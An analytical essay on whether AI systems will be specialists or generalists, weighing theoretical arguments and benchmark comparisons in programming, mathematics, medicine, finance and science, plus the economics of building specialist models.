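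The robot could avoid the conflict if it could tell a pan from an egg and had a separate grip setting for each. It would then need three parameters, two for grip and one for the camera, and would make no errors on either task. Two specialist robots would need four in total, because each would have to learn the camera correction separately. So the conflict came from a lack of capacity, and a slightly larger generalist would match both specialists.

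Many large models use a similar solution called a mixture of experts. Some of the model's parameters are shared, and the rest are divided into groups called experts. A router sends each piece of input to a few of these experts. Experts that handle different inputs can learn different parameter values, so training on one kind of input does less damage to what the model has learned about another.

Goldfeder and colleagues see this design as an admission that generality has limits, since the models do best when they specialise internally. But a user still deals with one system. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, points out that once trained, such a model is a single fixed function. The router chooses experts from the input alone, with no separate task label.

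Experts specialise more in some models than in others. In *DBES*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) recorded which experts five models used for subjects such as medicine, law, mathematics and coding. They scored how much each subject's pattern of expert use differed from those of other subjects, with 0 meaning identical patterns. Scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.64 for the three Qwen models, 0.22 to 0.40 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.26 to 0.42 for GLM-4.6. Wang and colleagues suggest that keeping subjects apart reduces negative transfer, but that sharing experts may help with work that crosses subjects. They also caution that specialised experts alone don't make a model perform well. The scores describe only which experts the models used, not how much negative transfer there was.

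### The cost of planning

Another argument for specialists is that planning is hard. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, much of what people mean by "do anything" is making plans and decisions under uncertainty. They cite proofs that planning is intractable in the worst case, even in a simple setting where true-or-false facts describe the world and each action changes a few of them. Forty such facts allow about a trillion situations, and each additional fact doubles the number. Planning is at least as hard when the results of actions are uncertain. They argue that a specialist can avoid much of this difficulty because it deals with fewer kinds of situations and can exploit what those situations have in common.

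But a narrow job can still contain very hard planning problems. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player only pushes boxes around a warehouse, yet its worst cases are as hard as those of the simple planning problems above. A general system only has to solve the problems people give it, and planning dinner or next year's budget is rarely a worst case. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that planning is often possible in practice. They claim only that there is no reason to expect broad generality to require few resources.

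This argument also gives little support to the forecast. A system that runs a ministry must track far more facts than one that runs a kitchen, so if the difficulty of planning pushes developers towards specialists, it should affect managing systems at least as much as servants.

### Why learning tasks together can help

The camera correction in the pan-and-egg example shows how positive transfer works. Two tasks that look different may need the same skill, and practice at either one improves it. If the robot had needed the same grip for both objects, training on pans would have helped it handle eggs, and the generalist would have learned faster than either specialist.

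A result in statistics called Stein's paradox makes combining tasks look attractive even when they seem to have nothing in common. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, discuss it as an argument against their own view. Suppose a statistician has one noisy measurement of each of three unrelated quantities. The obvious approach is to use each measurement as it stands. But under standard assumptions about the noise, shrinking all three by an amount that depends on the whole set gives a lower total squared error on average, whatever the true values are. For instance, if the measurements are 2, 1 and 1 and the noise has a variance of 1, the standard formula multiplies each by:

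1 − 1 / (2² + 1² + 1²) = 5/6

The estimates become about 1.67, 0.83 and 0.83.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that the paradox ignores the computation required and assumes all the data are safe to learn from. Combining data from many sources can expose private information or let a malicious contributor corrupt the whole system. The guarantee also covers only the total error. The estimate of a particular quantity can get worse, so someone who cares only about that quantity may still be better off with a specialist.

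The best-known argument for general methods is *The Bitter Lesson*, by the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019). It concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods which take advantage of computing power work best in the end, "and by a large margin". Sutton attributes this to the falling cost of computing. Researchers tend to plan as if the computing available to them were fixed, so they build in human knowledge of the problem to get better results sooner. Then much more computing becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake theirs.

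A general method can produce a narrow system, so Sutton's argument for general methods is not an argument for general systems, though people often take it as one. Someone could train a network on only protein data, using the same method that others use for language. Goldfeder and colleagues agree with Sutton and also make this distinction. They write that as computing grows, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts how they fold, but the system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins.

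The two claims are compatible. But if one method works for many subjects, adding a subject may require only more data, without the extra labour it took in the days of Mycin and Deep Blue.

### A theorem in favour of generalists

Dalla Riva proves a result that seems to favour generalists outright. It concerns language models, which learn by predicting the next word or part of a word, and starts from the distinctions a model makes between situations. For example, a model that does a household's accounts can treat fresh and spoiled milk as the same thing, because the bottle cost the same either way. A model that gives instructions in the kitchen has to tell them apart, because the correct next word is "pour" for fresh milk and "discard" for spoiled milk.

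A model's average prediction error can't fall below a certain minimum, because some words are unpredictable even to someone who knows the whole situation. Any error above this minimum is excess loss. Dalla Riva shows that the best possible predictions from a given set of distinctions have zero excess loss only if the model never merges situations that require different predictions. If the accounts model worked in the kitchen, and milk was equally likely to be fresh or spoiled, it could do no better than giving "pour" and "discard" a 50% chance each. Its excess loss would then be one bit each time it chose between them.

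The theorem has three parts:

1. If a generalist has zero excess loss on an equal mixture of tasks, it has zero excess loss on each of them, so it matches every specialist at the specialist's own task.
2. If a specialist merges two situations that another task needs to keep apart, it has some excess loss on that other task.
3. The generalist therefore beats that specialist on any mixture of work that includes such a pair of situations.

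The first part follows because the generalist's excess loss on the mixture is the average of its excess losses on the separate tasks. None of these can be negative, so their average can be zero only if they are all zero.

This also shows why the condition of zero excess loss matters so much. A generalist that is nearly perfect on average can still be much worse than a specialist at a particular task. If its excess loss averages 0.01 bits per word across 100 tasks, all of that loss could come from one task, on which it would be a full bit per word worse than a perfect specialist.

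To meet the condition, a real model first needs enough capacity. If no model of a given size can make all the distinctions that the tasks need, every model of that size will have some excess loss, and the theorem's guarantee no longer applies, as with the robot that has only one grip setting. Dalla Riva's analysis suggests that a model under pressure to stay simple will first lose the distinctions that improve prediction least for the capacity they use. These might include distinctions that matter to only a few households.

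The theorem also assumes that the model makes the best possible use of the distinctions it has, and real models may not. It doesn't show that ordinary training would find a model with zero excess loss. And it requires one fixed model for all the tasks, so it doesn't cover a company that fine-tunes a separate copy for its robots.

One of Dalla Riva's experiments suggests that a task may not need a large share of a model's training. He trained very small language models on computer code and tested whether they predicted correctly bracketed code better than code with scrambled brackets. When all the training code had its brackets removed, the models showed essentially no difference (a score of −0.002). The score rose to 0.46 when 10% of the code had brackets and to 0.78 when all of it did. More than half the benefit came from the first tenth, which is encouraging for generalists that have to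 divide their training among many tasks. But the experiment covered only one skill in tiny models and didn't measure whether learning about brackets made them worse at anything else.

### The case for specialised machines

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that machines should be specialised even if general ones perform well. They accept that too much specialisation is bad for people, because repetitive work is boring and can harm workers' health, but they don't think anyone has a duty to protect an algorithm from boredom.

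They call a system general if outside users can ask it to do many different tasks, however complicated it is inside. Generality in this sense is close to deployed scope. A robot that runs on an enormous language model but accepts only ten kinds of request is therefore specialised.

Their first argument is that general models are harder to secure. Models with more parameters are harder to protect against leaks of private data and against malicious training examples. Models that accept longer inputs give attackers more room to write prompts that get around the models' restrictions. General models also need training data from many different sources, which makes harmful material harder to find and remove. But most of these weaknesses come from the size of the model and its data, so a specialised robot built on a large general model would inherit many of them.

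Their engineering argument applies better to such a robot. Engineers usually divide a complex system into modules with clear jobs, so that they can test each one separately and give it only the access it needs. An attacker who takes over a module that can only read a shopping list can do limited damage. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short code for checking whether the file has changed. Because it does only this, researchers have been able to study it thoroughly for decades, and virtually all complex software now relies on it.

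Arguments for specialist AI also draw on economics. Adam Smith described a pin factory that divided the work into eighteen operations and produced far more as a result. David Ricardo showed that a less productive country can still benefit a more productive one by specialising in what it does least badly. These arguments are less convincing for software. Smith's workers saved time by not switching between jobs, but switching takes a computer program very little time. Ricardo's argument depends on the more productive country having a limited number of workers, whereas a company can run another copy of its best model if it has enough computing power.

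El-Mhamdi and colleagues recognise that specialisation can go too far. They borrow the word "hypertelia" from biology, where it describes an organ that has grown so large that it hinders the animal, such as a deer's overly heavy antlers. Similarly, a tool that fits one setting too closely may stop working anywhere else. This is a serious risk for a household robot, because people move their furniture, buy new appliances and grow older. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also admit that some jobs, such as drafting emails, are hard to turn into modules because they are very hard to specify in advance.

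If developers followed this advice, managing systems might be too narrow for the forecast to hold. El-Mhamdi and colleagues compare modular software to the separation of powers, which stops any one person or group from making the laws, enforcing them and also judging cases. They also describe company towns, where one firm ran the shops, schools and housing as well as the factory, and did many of these jobs badly. Both comparisons are reasons not to put a single general system in charge of a government, but they are much weaker reasons not to build a robot that both cooks and cleans.

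### Proteins and laundry

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that one AI should not fold both proteins and laundry, mainly because of the no-free-lunch theorem and negative transfer. They think a system that did both would be highly unlikely to beat a specialist at either, and they cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, as an example of what specialisation can achieve.

In their more careful version of the claim, a combined system would fall short of the protein specialist "unless it internally recovers specialization", for example by routing different inputs to different parts of itself. Mixture-of-experts models already do this to some extent. With that exception, the claim is mostly about how developers should organise a system internally, and it leaves open how many tasks one product could do.

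Proteins and laundry are also an unusually favourable pair for specialists. Predicting a protein's shape involves chemistry and folding a shirt involves handling cloth, so practising one helps little with the other. But laundry and dishes both require a robot to find objects in a cluttered room, judge how to hold them and put them away, so a robot that learns both may well do better at each. Accounting and ordering stock similarly rely on many of the same records and calculations.

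Matching the best possible specialist matters less in housework than in science. A slightly more accurate protein model might lead to a better drug, but most families would probably accept slightly worse shirt-folding from a robot that could also cook.

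## Specialists and generalists tested on the same tasks

In theory, a specialist can beat a generalist at a task or lose to it, depending on how much capacity each has and how much the tasks have in common. Since about 2023, researchers and companies have run enough direct comparisons to see what happens in practice, but few are fair. The general model is often newer and larger, or one side has far more computing power, and the testers often sell one of the products being tested.

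A specialist's results also depend on which general model it is compared with. A company that tunes a general model for one job can compare the tuned model with the original, to measure what the tuning achieved, or with the best general model on the market, to see which a customer should buy. The tuned model often beats the original but loses to the best general model.

### Programming contests

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students. It has six problems worth up to 100 points each, and contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem. In 2024 OpenAI entered a specialised system called o1-ioi, which it described in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). OpenAI started with o1, a general model that reasons at length before answering, and trained it further on hard programming problems. Engineers also designed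 a procedure for choosing which programs to submit. The system wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, ran them on test inputs, grouped those that gave the same outputs and submitted the most promising ones.

At the live contest o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, around the middle of the human field. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model. This time there was no elaborate selection procedure. The model wrote about 1,000 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computing to produce. They scored 396, above the gold-medal mark of about 360. OpenAI also estimated ratings on CodeForces, a website for programming contests:

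| System | CodeForces rating | IOI 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (general) | 1673 | – |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | – |
| o1-ioi with the selection procedure | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 (general) | 2724 | 396 |

During training, o3 learned to do some of what the engineers had built by hand. When an answer was hard to check, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the two programs' outputs.

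OpenAI ran all these tests itself, and it trained o3 with much more computing power than o1. The fairest comparison in the table is between o1 and o1-ioi, because they share a starting point, and o1-ioi, the specialist, scored much higher. Its extra training added 134 points to the rating, and the selection procedure added another 407. The step from o1 to o3 added 1,051 points, almost twice those two gains combined.

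A model specialized for programming contests has since done much better. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, tuned NVIDIA's large Nemotron model on worked solutions to programming problems and ran it during the 2026 IOI. It scored 535.4, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. The run was unofficial and unsupervised. The model had the same limits on time and submissions as the human contestants, but it used up to 760 NVIDIA GB300 chips.

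The specialist won even though it scored lower than a general model on single attempts. On the 2025 problems, the general model GLM-5.2 earned an average of 66.0% of the points in one attempt. The tuned Nemotron earned 59.4%, although it had learned from solutions that GLM-5.2 wrote. The team then compressed Nemotron to make it 3.7 times faster, which cut its score to 52.8%. That speed let it write 1,800 programs for each problem in 2026 and use the scores from early submissions to improve later ones. The 2026 results compare it with people, not with GLM-5.2 on the same chips, so they don't show that a specialist would beat a generalist with equal resources.

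Tuning helped small models most. A version of Nemotron that uses 3 billion parameters at a time went from 21.7% to 48.5% on the 2025 problems, slightly ahead of the untuned large version (45.5%), which uses 55 billion. A company that needs a cheap or fast system for one job may therefore have good reason to choose a specialised one, even if the largest general models do the job better.

### Mathematical olympiads

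The leading AI systems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) were specialists. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Together with a separate geometry program, it solved four of the six problems, a silver-medal result. This took two to three days, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), while students get nine hours.

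A year later, general models did better while working in ordinary language. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an experimental general-purpose model from OpenAI solved five problems within the contest's time limits, scoring 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Former IMO medallists, rather than the IMO itself, graded its proofs. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score, which was officially certified.

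These systems had some specialised help. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, DeepMind gave Gemini extra training on theorem-proving, a set of good solutions to earlier problems and general tips on IMO questions. The article fairly describes this as far less preparation than a human contestant gets. But the general models already available to the public did much worse. xAI's Grok 4 scored 11.9%, and the best of them was Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Epoch AI's *We Didn't Learn Much from the IMO*.

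At the 2026 maths Olympiad, the official graders gave full marks to systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote), and to only seven of the 666 human contestants. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) contrasts this with the 35 points of the year before. The Straits Times also reports perfect scores for four other systems, which an investor tested himself. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) points out that AI agents based on Claude graded those four, so their scores are not equivalent to the official results.

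The official results don't settle how well an untuned model does, because the news reports don't explain how far either company prepared its system for the contest. Two other tests are more useful:

- *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a Nemotron model tuned for olympiad mathematics. Official graders gave it 30 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff. It got only one point each on Problems 3 and 6.
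- *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of five models that their makers sell or release for general use. Claude Fable 5 completed all six problems, both in its maker's own coding software and in AutoFyn, a program that manages long tasks. AI models audited the proofs and three past medallists reviewed the audits.

The general model scored 12 points higher than the olympiad specialist, but different graders marked their proofs, which can change a score by a few points. The specialist's own automated checkers had put its score at about 32, which was too high because they accepted flawed proofs that the official graders rejected. An error of that size would not close the 12-point gap.

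The strongest evidence of breadth comes from *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026), which reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, working through repeated rounds of solving and review, reached the 2026 gold-medal scores in mathematics, physics, chemistry and informatics. AlphaProof could not have entered the last three contests. The result depends on the software around the model. On a separate set of 304 formal mathematics problems, the same procedure raised the number the model solved from 112 to 251.

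### Medicine

Early medical comparisons had mixed results. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) reported that small models (345 million parameters) trained on hospital notes substantially outperformed large general models given only instructions and a few examples. Later that year, Microsoft's *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* reported that GPT-4, with carefully designed prompts and no special training, beat Google's specialised Med-PaLM 2 by a large margin on medical exam questions.

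*Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) found that medical versions of the LLaMA model reasoned better than ordinary LLaMA models of the same size, but GPT-4 beat them all. However, GPT-4 did badly at picking out disease names in text. It scored 71.3 on a scale that penalizes both missed names and false alarms, while the best purpose-built system scored 90.0.

Two studies from 2026 compared newer general models with tools that doctors use at work, and they reached opposite conclusions. One began as the preprint *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) and appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 with newer models. The other is *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026). Both tested OpenEvidence, a language model trained on medical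 literature, which its maker says an estimated 40% of doctors use. The table covers the part of each study in which doctors judged answers to real clinical questions.

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Clinical tools | OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI | OpenEvidence |
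| Source of the questions | An institution's ChatGPT service | OpenEvidence users |
| Number of questions | 100 | 620 |
| Doctors | 12, from one institution | 149, from 36 states |
| Method | Scored each answer on its own | Chose between two answers |
| Higher rated | General models | OpenEvidence |

Both results could be correct, because each study took its questions from people who already used the type of tool that won. Doctors may send different questions to ChatGPT than to OpenEvidence, and each company has presumably improved its product for the questions its users ask.

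Both studies also have problems with independence. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction of the first study. The company said the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and hadn't disclosed this. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that they had disclosed their relevant interests under the journal's rules. The study had originally relied on public test questions, which general models may have seen in training, and on AI models as judges. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, a reviewer wrote that the design had "fundamental flaws". The researchers added the doctors' questions in response to the reviews.

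In the second study, OpenEvidence carried out the survey and paid the doctors, although none of the researchers worked for it. It emailed 12,000 doctors, but only 149 finished the survey, and about half of those had OpenEvidence accounts. Doctors without accounts also preferred OpenEvidence, but by a smaller margin.

Feng and colleagues scored each system by its wins minus its losses, as a percentage of its comparisons. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. Answer length may explain part of GPT-5.5's low score, since its answers were usually the shortest and doctors tended to rate longer answers as more accurate. Length can't explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about as long. On questions from a public test, OpenEvidence's accuracy lead fell to 14.1 points.

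Some doctors use both types of tool. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a medical research centre, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes a tricky case to a general model.

Google's MedGemma, a family of small models trained for medicine, shows a similar division. *PsychiatryBench* reports that MedGemma outperformed nearly all the general models at assigning specific psychiatric diagnoses. But it scored 82–88% on open-ended work such as writing a treatment plan, where the best general models scored about 96%. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma beat much larger general models on medical images. The model that used the most computing in that comparison used 500 times as much as MedGemma's smallest version.

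*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medical models did no better than several general ones, but it warns that the models also differed in age, size and overall ability. A general model's win therefore doesn't show that medical training is useless.

### Finance

One of the best-known examples of a specialist losing to a general model comes from finance. *BloombergGPT* (2023) describes a model with 50 billion parameters that Bloomberg, the financial data company, trained on text that was a little over half financial. In the company's own comparison, it did better on most financial tasks than three openly released general models. One of the three, GPT-NeoX, had taken only a third as much computing to train as Bloomberg's model.

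The comparison didn't include GPT-4, which OpenAI had released about two weeks before Bloomberg's paper appeared. One test, ConvFinQA, consists of a series of questions about figures in company reports. *A Comprehensive Survey on Integrating Large Language Models with Knowledge-Based Methods* (2025) gives BloombergGPT's accuracy on it as 43%, below the 47% of ordinary people recruited online. GPT-4 scored 69–76% without any examples. GPT-4 surely took much more computing than BloombergGPT, though nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how much, so the result is weak evidence about whether financial training helps.

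*FinGPT* (2023) estimates that BloombergGPT cost $2.67 million to train and argues that such a model goes out of date quickly because markets change. It proposes cheaply adapting existing general models instead. This still produces a financial specialist, but developers can rebuild it every year from a better general model.

### Proteins, chess and weather

In some fields, no general system seriously competes with the specialists. The best example is AlphaFold, which predicts the position of each atom in a protein. Google DeepMind trained it on protein shapes measured in laboratories. It compares related proteins from many species, because two positions in a protein's chain of amino acids that tend to change together are often close to each other once the chain has folded.

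CASP, an unusually fair test of protein structure prediction, gives teams the sequences of proteins whose shapes nobody has published. In 2020 AlphaFold's median score was about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory measurement and far ahead of the other teams. Those teams had also built specialists, so CASP doesn't compare AlphaFold with a generalist. But although a language model is trained on a lot of text about proteins, very little of it would help the model work out the positions of thousands of atoms.

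In weather forecasting, too, one specialist system has outperformed another. Google DeepMind's GraphCast learned from about four decades of gridded global records of temperature, wind and pressure. In 2023 its developers reported that it beat the leading conventional forecasting system on about 90% of their measures and could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. The conventional system simulates the physics of the atmosphere on a supercomputer.

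Chess allows a more direct comparison, because people can write moves as text and general models have read thousands of games. OpenAI's o3 won a chess tournament that Google held for general language models in August 2025. Magnus Carlsen, who commented on the final, thought o3 played about as well as an ordinary club player. Later models may well be stronger than o3, but the best chess engine, Stockfish, was already much better than Carlsen. It examines millions of positions a second and can run on a phone.

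A general system doesn't have to match these programs if it can use them. Researchers at Stanford had a group of language-model agents design antibody fragments against the coronavirus, and the agents chose AlphaFold as one of their tools. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes how GPT-5.2 Pro solved several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and a specialised system called Aristotle translated the proofs into Lean. The problems were fairly easy, and some already had published solutions.

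A managing system could hand work to specialists in the same way. It might get a sales forecast from one program and a delivery route from another, then decide what to order. The whole system would be broad and also very good at forecasting, even if its language model was not.

### When each side wins

Generalists seem to do best when a task relies on language and reasoning that it shares with many other tasks, as with Olympiad problems and company reports. Specialists seem to do best when their data have an unusual form, as with protein shapes, weather grids and medical images, or when the job rewards speed and low cost. This pattern fits most of the cases.

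It fits less well elsewhere. Disease names appear in ordinary text, yet a purpose-built program was much better than GPT-4 at finding them, probably because the task depends more on following exact labelling rules than on reasoning. Chess moves are also easy to write as text, but the chess engine wins because it can check many positions very quickly. The doctors who preferred OpenEvidence were judging written answers to questions that general models can also answer, so careful engineering for one group of users can be enough for a specialist to win.

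The age and size of the models matter at least as much as the type of task. Most of the specialists that lost were compared with a later or much larger general model. When the specialist and the generalist started from the same model, extra training on the task usually helped, as it did for o1-ioi, both Nemotron programming models and the medical versions of LLaMA. A developer can therefore expect to improve a good general model at housework or accounting by training it on that work.

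A specialist in this sense need not be narrow, so this does not necessarily favour the forecast's second premise, that developers will make each system no more general than its job demands. MedGemma was only slightly worse on general tests than the model it came from. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) likewise concludes that BloombergGPT kept its general abilities despite its financial training. These models became better at their jobs because their developers added specialist training, and removing other abilities would not have helped.

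Much of managing is reading, writing, calculating and deciding, and general models have overtaken specialists at this kind of work. A servant robot's movements are more like protein shapes or weather, because the data have their own form and little of the information exists in text. The robot also has to react in a fraction of a second. So the forecast could be right about robots' control software whether or not housework is simple. A general model could still decide what the robot should do next and leave the movements to a specialist model.

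### The early debate over GPT-3

In 2020, soon after OpenAI released GPT-3, people debated online whether general AI systems would replace specialised ones. One side noted that it was easier to build a separate program for each Atari game than one program that played them all well, and that cells in larger animals and workers in larger economies also tend to specialise. Their forecast that general systems would not replace specialised ones proved wrong for language and reasoning within about five years, but it still holds for chess and work on proteins.

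The other side's arguments have mostly held up better. One was that if we had a trillion Shakespearean sonnets, the best way to build a sonnet-writing program would be to train it on nothing else, but since there are so few, it makes sense to train it on English in general and then on the sonnets. NVIDIA's contest models were likewise trained on general data first and specialized data second. Chess fits the case where data is plentiful, because a chess program can generate as many games as needed by playing itself. Proteins are an exception. AlphaFold had fewer than 200,000 measured shapes to learn from, but training it on English first would not have helped.

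They also expected general systems to win customers by being easier to use, since anyone can describe a new task in plain English. That was a good prediction about chatbots, but convenience can also favour specialist systems. Joel Selanikio, one of the doctors Spichak interviewed, prefers OpenEvidence partly because it is laid out for clinicians and gives references.

Another argument was that coordinating several narrow systems takes effort. The reply was that AI might become good at coordinating them. General models that use AlphaFold or Aristotle now do some of this coordination.

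The most accurate prediction, made in passing, was that developers might use general systems in training and still give customers narrow ones. A company can start from a model trained on text about a wide range of subjects, tune it for one profession and sell it only to that profession, as with the medical tools.

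## Whether builders choose narrow or general systems

A company may choose to sell a narrow system that does the job slightly worse than a general one but costs much less to run, or it may restrict a general system because mistakes could injure someone or break the law. So the forecast's second premise, that developers will make each system no more general than its job demands, depends on costs and deliberate limits as well as on test results.

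### Drexler's market of services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) made the fullest case for expecting narrow systems. It described Comprehensive AI Services, a large collection of systems that each provide a service, such as translation or engineering design. Some services coordinate others, and some develop new ones. Together they could do any task, although no single one could do them all. Other writers had imagined advanced AI as a single agent that improves itself until it can do everything.

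Human economies divide labour in much the same way. A restaurant buys its flour, electricity and bookkeeping from other firms, and a country can produce almost anything even though each firm in it makes only a few things.

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People value AI for the tasks it does, and no single service needs every ability.
2. New tasks will keep appearing, so people also need a way to develop new services.
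3. Developing services is itself work that a set of AI services can do.
4. So there is no compelling practical reason to build one agent that does everything.

Drexler distinguishes having a skill from being able to acquire it. An online translator, for example, doesn't need to include the software and data used to train it. He also expects diminishing returns from making one system cover the full range of human knowledge. As evidence, he cites an early mixture-of-experts translation model whose experts came to specialise in different aspects of language without anyone assigning those specialities.

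He pictures tasks as points on a map, with similar tasks close together. Each service is a tile that covers part of the map, and a more general service is a bigger tile. Software finds the tile nearest to each request. If a request falls in a gap between tiles, a development service builds or adapts a service to fill it, so the first such request takes longer. For example, a household might ask its robot to descale an espresso machine when the nearest existing service only descales kettles. The owner would notice a delay, after which the robot could do the new chore.

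This supports the second premise as a claim about components, but it doesn't support the forecast's conclusion, because a servant robot and a managing system would both be collections of narrow services, and each would be as broad as the services it could call on. A robot with an internet connection could use a tax service as easily as a ministry could.

Drexler also says that a narrow task can require broad knowledge. A translation system might do better work if it knew psychology, history and chemistry, even though it only translated text.

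### Tasks that don't come apart

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, agreed that AI services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single system that could do them all. But he doubted the services would stay separate.

His first reason was that many complex tasks don't divide into parts. While writing his essay, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and continually revise it. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote about them. He accepted that an advanced system might have modules, but thought it would be uncompetitive to insist on modules whose roles people could specify or understand.

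He also pointed out that people use mostly the same mental abilities for all their tasks. If many services needed the same abilities, combining those services in one system would be more efficient, particularly if the system could learn new tasks quickly.

His last reason is that someone has to combine the services, and doing that well for unfamiliar tasks takes a broad understanding of the world. A human chief executive might do it at first. But once the executive can't improve on one AI's strategy or on how another carries it out, the firm has little reason to keep the executive, and Ngo expects the narrow systems to merge into one that makes the decisions. If he is right, the pressure towards generality is strongest in systems that manage, which the forecast depends on. A household also has to coordinate its services, but the family can do much of that by telling the robot what to do next.

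*How Lumpy AI Services?* (Hanson 2019) collects other replies. The AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that in the history of deep learning, systems trained end to end, straight from input to final output, have tended to beat systems that people built in stages. He therefore expected a single agent to outperform services at most tasks once somebody could build one, though he expected services to arrive first because structured approaches need less computing power. Another critic, Peter McCluskey, considered how AI might cure cancer. Under Drexler's approach, people would break the goal into narrower ones and check each, which might delay a cure by hours or by months. McCluskey wasn't sure the delay would be enough to make people choose a single agent.

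### How big is an efficient service?

Hanson, an economist, thinks the two sides disagree mainly about how large the most efficient services will be. He calls a service "lumpy" if it covers many tasks and would be much less efficient if split up. Economists have studied a similar question about firms, which they call "make versus buy". A firm does better to make something itself when the work needs close coordination with its main decisions, or when it is hard to write a useful contract with a supplier. Otherwise, buying is usually better.

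Hanson notes that Marx and Engels expected capitalism to end in a few giant firms, and that most scholars now reject this. He suspects that people who expect one AI to do everything are making the same mistake and, like beginners, underestimating how much structure large software needs. But large companies struggle partly because their managers can't read every report, a limit that software may not share because copies of one model can read a great many.

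The test still gives sensible results for individual jobs. Cooking and cleaning need close coordination, because a robot shouldn't mop the floor while another carries hot soup across it. The family's taxes only require handing over some documents once a year, so the robot's maker can leave them to someone else. In a shop, prices depend on stock and stock depends on expected sales, so one system should probably handle pricing, stock and sales forecasts. Many firms already buy payroll from outside, though. By this reasoning, an efficient servant needs to be general only across physical chores, and an efficient manager only across decisions that affect one another.

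### Foundation models change the costs

One later objection to Drexler's report, which he published shortly before OpenAI announced GPT-2, is that it left out foundation models. The report mentions fine-tuning and reusing a trained service for similar tasks, but it doesn't give a central role to a single expensive model from which developers make most of the services.

Adapting one foundation model to many services can be cheaper than training a separate system for each. Suppose a company wants 50 services. Training each one from scratch for $100 million would cost $5 billion in total. Training one foundation model for $1 billion and adapting it to each service for $2 million would cost $1.1 billion. With these numbers, the foundation model is cheaper for 11 or more services.

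The services can still be narrow when they reach customers, so the objection doesn't refute all of Drexler's account. But leaving out an ability no longer saves much on development, as it did when Mycin and Deep Blue were built. The main remaining saving is in running costs, since a smaller model needs less computing for each request.

### When a specialist pays for itself

Building a specialist pays when:

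development cost < number of uses × saving per use

Suppose a general model costs 2 cents per request and a specialist would cost 0.5 cents, a saving of 1.5 cents. If the specialist costs $300,000 to develop, it pays for itself after 20 million requests. The time this takes depends on how often customers use it:

| User | Requests a day | Time to recover $300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of 50,000 household robots | 2,000,000 | 10 days |
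| Maker of 500 household robots | 20,000 | 1,000 days |
| One ministry's managing system | 2,000 | 10,000 days (27 years) |

The ministry's requests would probably be much bigger. If each one needed 100 times as much computing, a specialist would save $1.50 per request, and the ministry would recover the cost of developing it in 100 days. But this assumes that a single specialist could handle everything. If the ministry had 50 kinds of work and each needed its own specialist, development would cost $15 million, which would take 5,000 days to recover. If the large robot maker also developed 50 specialists, it would recover the cost in 500 days, because tens of thousands of homes need the same things done.

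These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real difference. Specialising is worthwhile when people repeat the same kind of work many times. Household robots and companions are mass-market products, so their makers can spread the cost of specialising over many customers, while a system that runs one organisation faces a wider mix of problems, each less often. Cost alone could make these products narrower than managing systems, even if their jobs demanded equal breadth. A managing system sold to thousands of similar shops would be an exception.

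Falling prices make specialists harder to justify. Suppose the price of the general model halves every year while the specialist's stays the same. The maker of 500 robots handles 7.3 million requests a year:

| Year | General model | Specialist | Saving in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 cents | 0.5 cents | $109,500 |
| 2 | 1 cent | 0.5 cents | $36,500 |
| 3 | 0.5 cents | 0.5 cents | $0 |

The maker saves $146,000 in total and never recovers its $300,000. It would still lose money if the specialist's price also halved every year, because its savings would total at most $219,000. This is hardly a concern for the maker of 50,000 robots, which recovers the cost in ten days.

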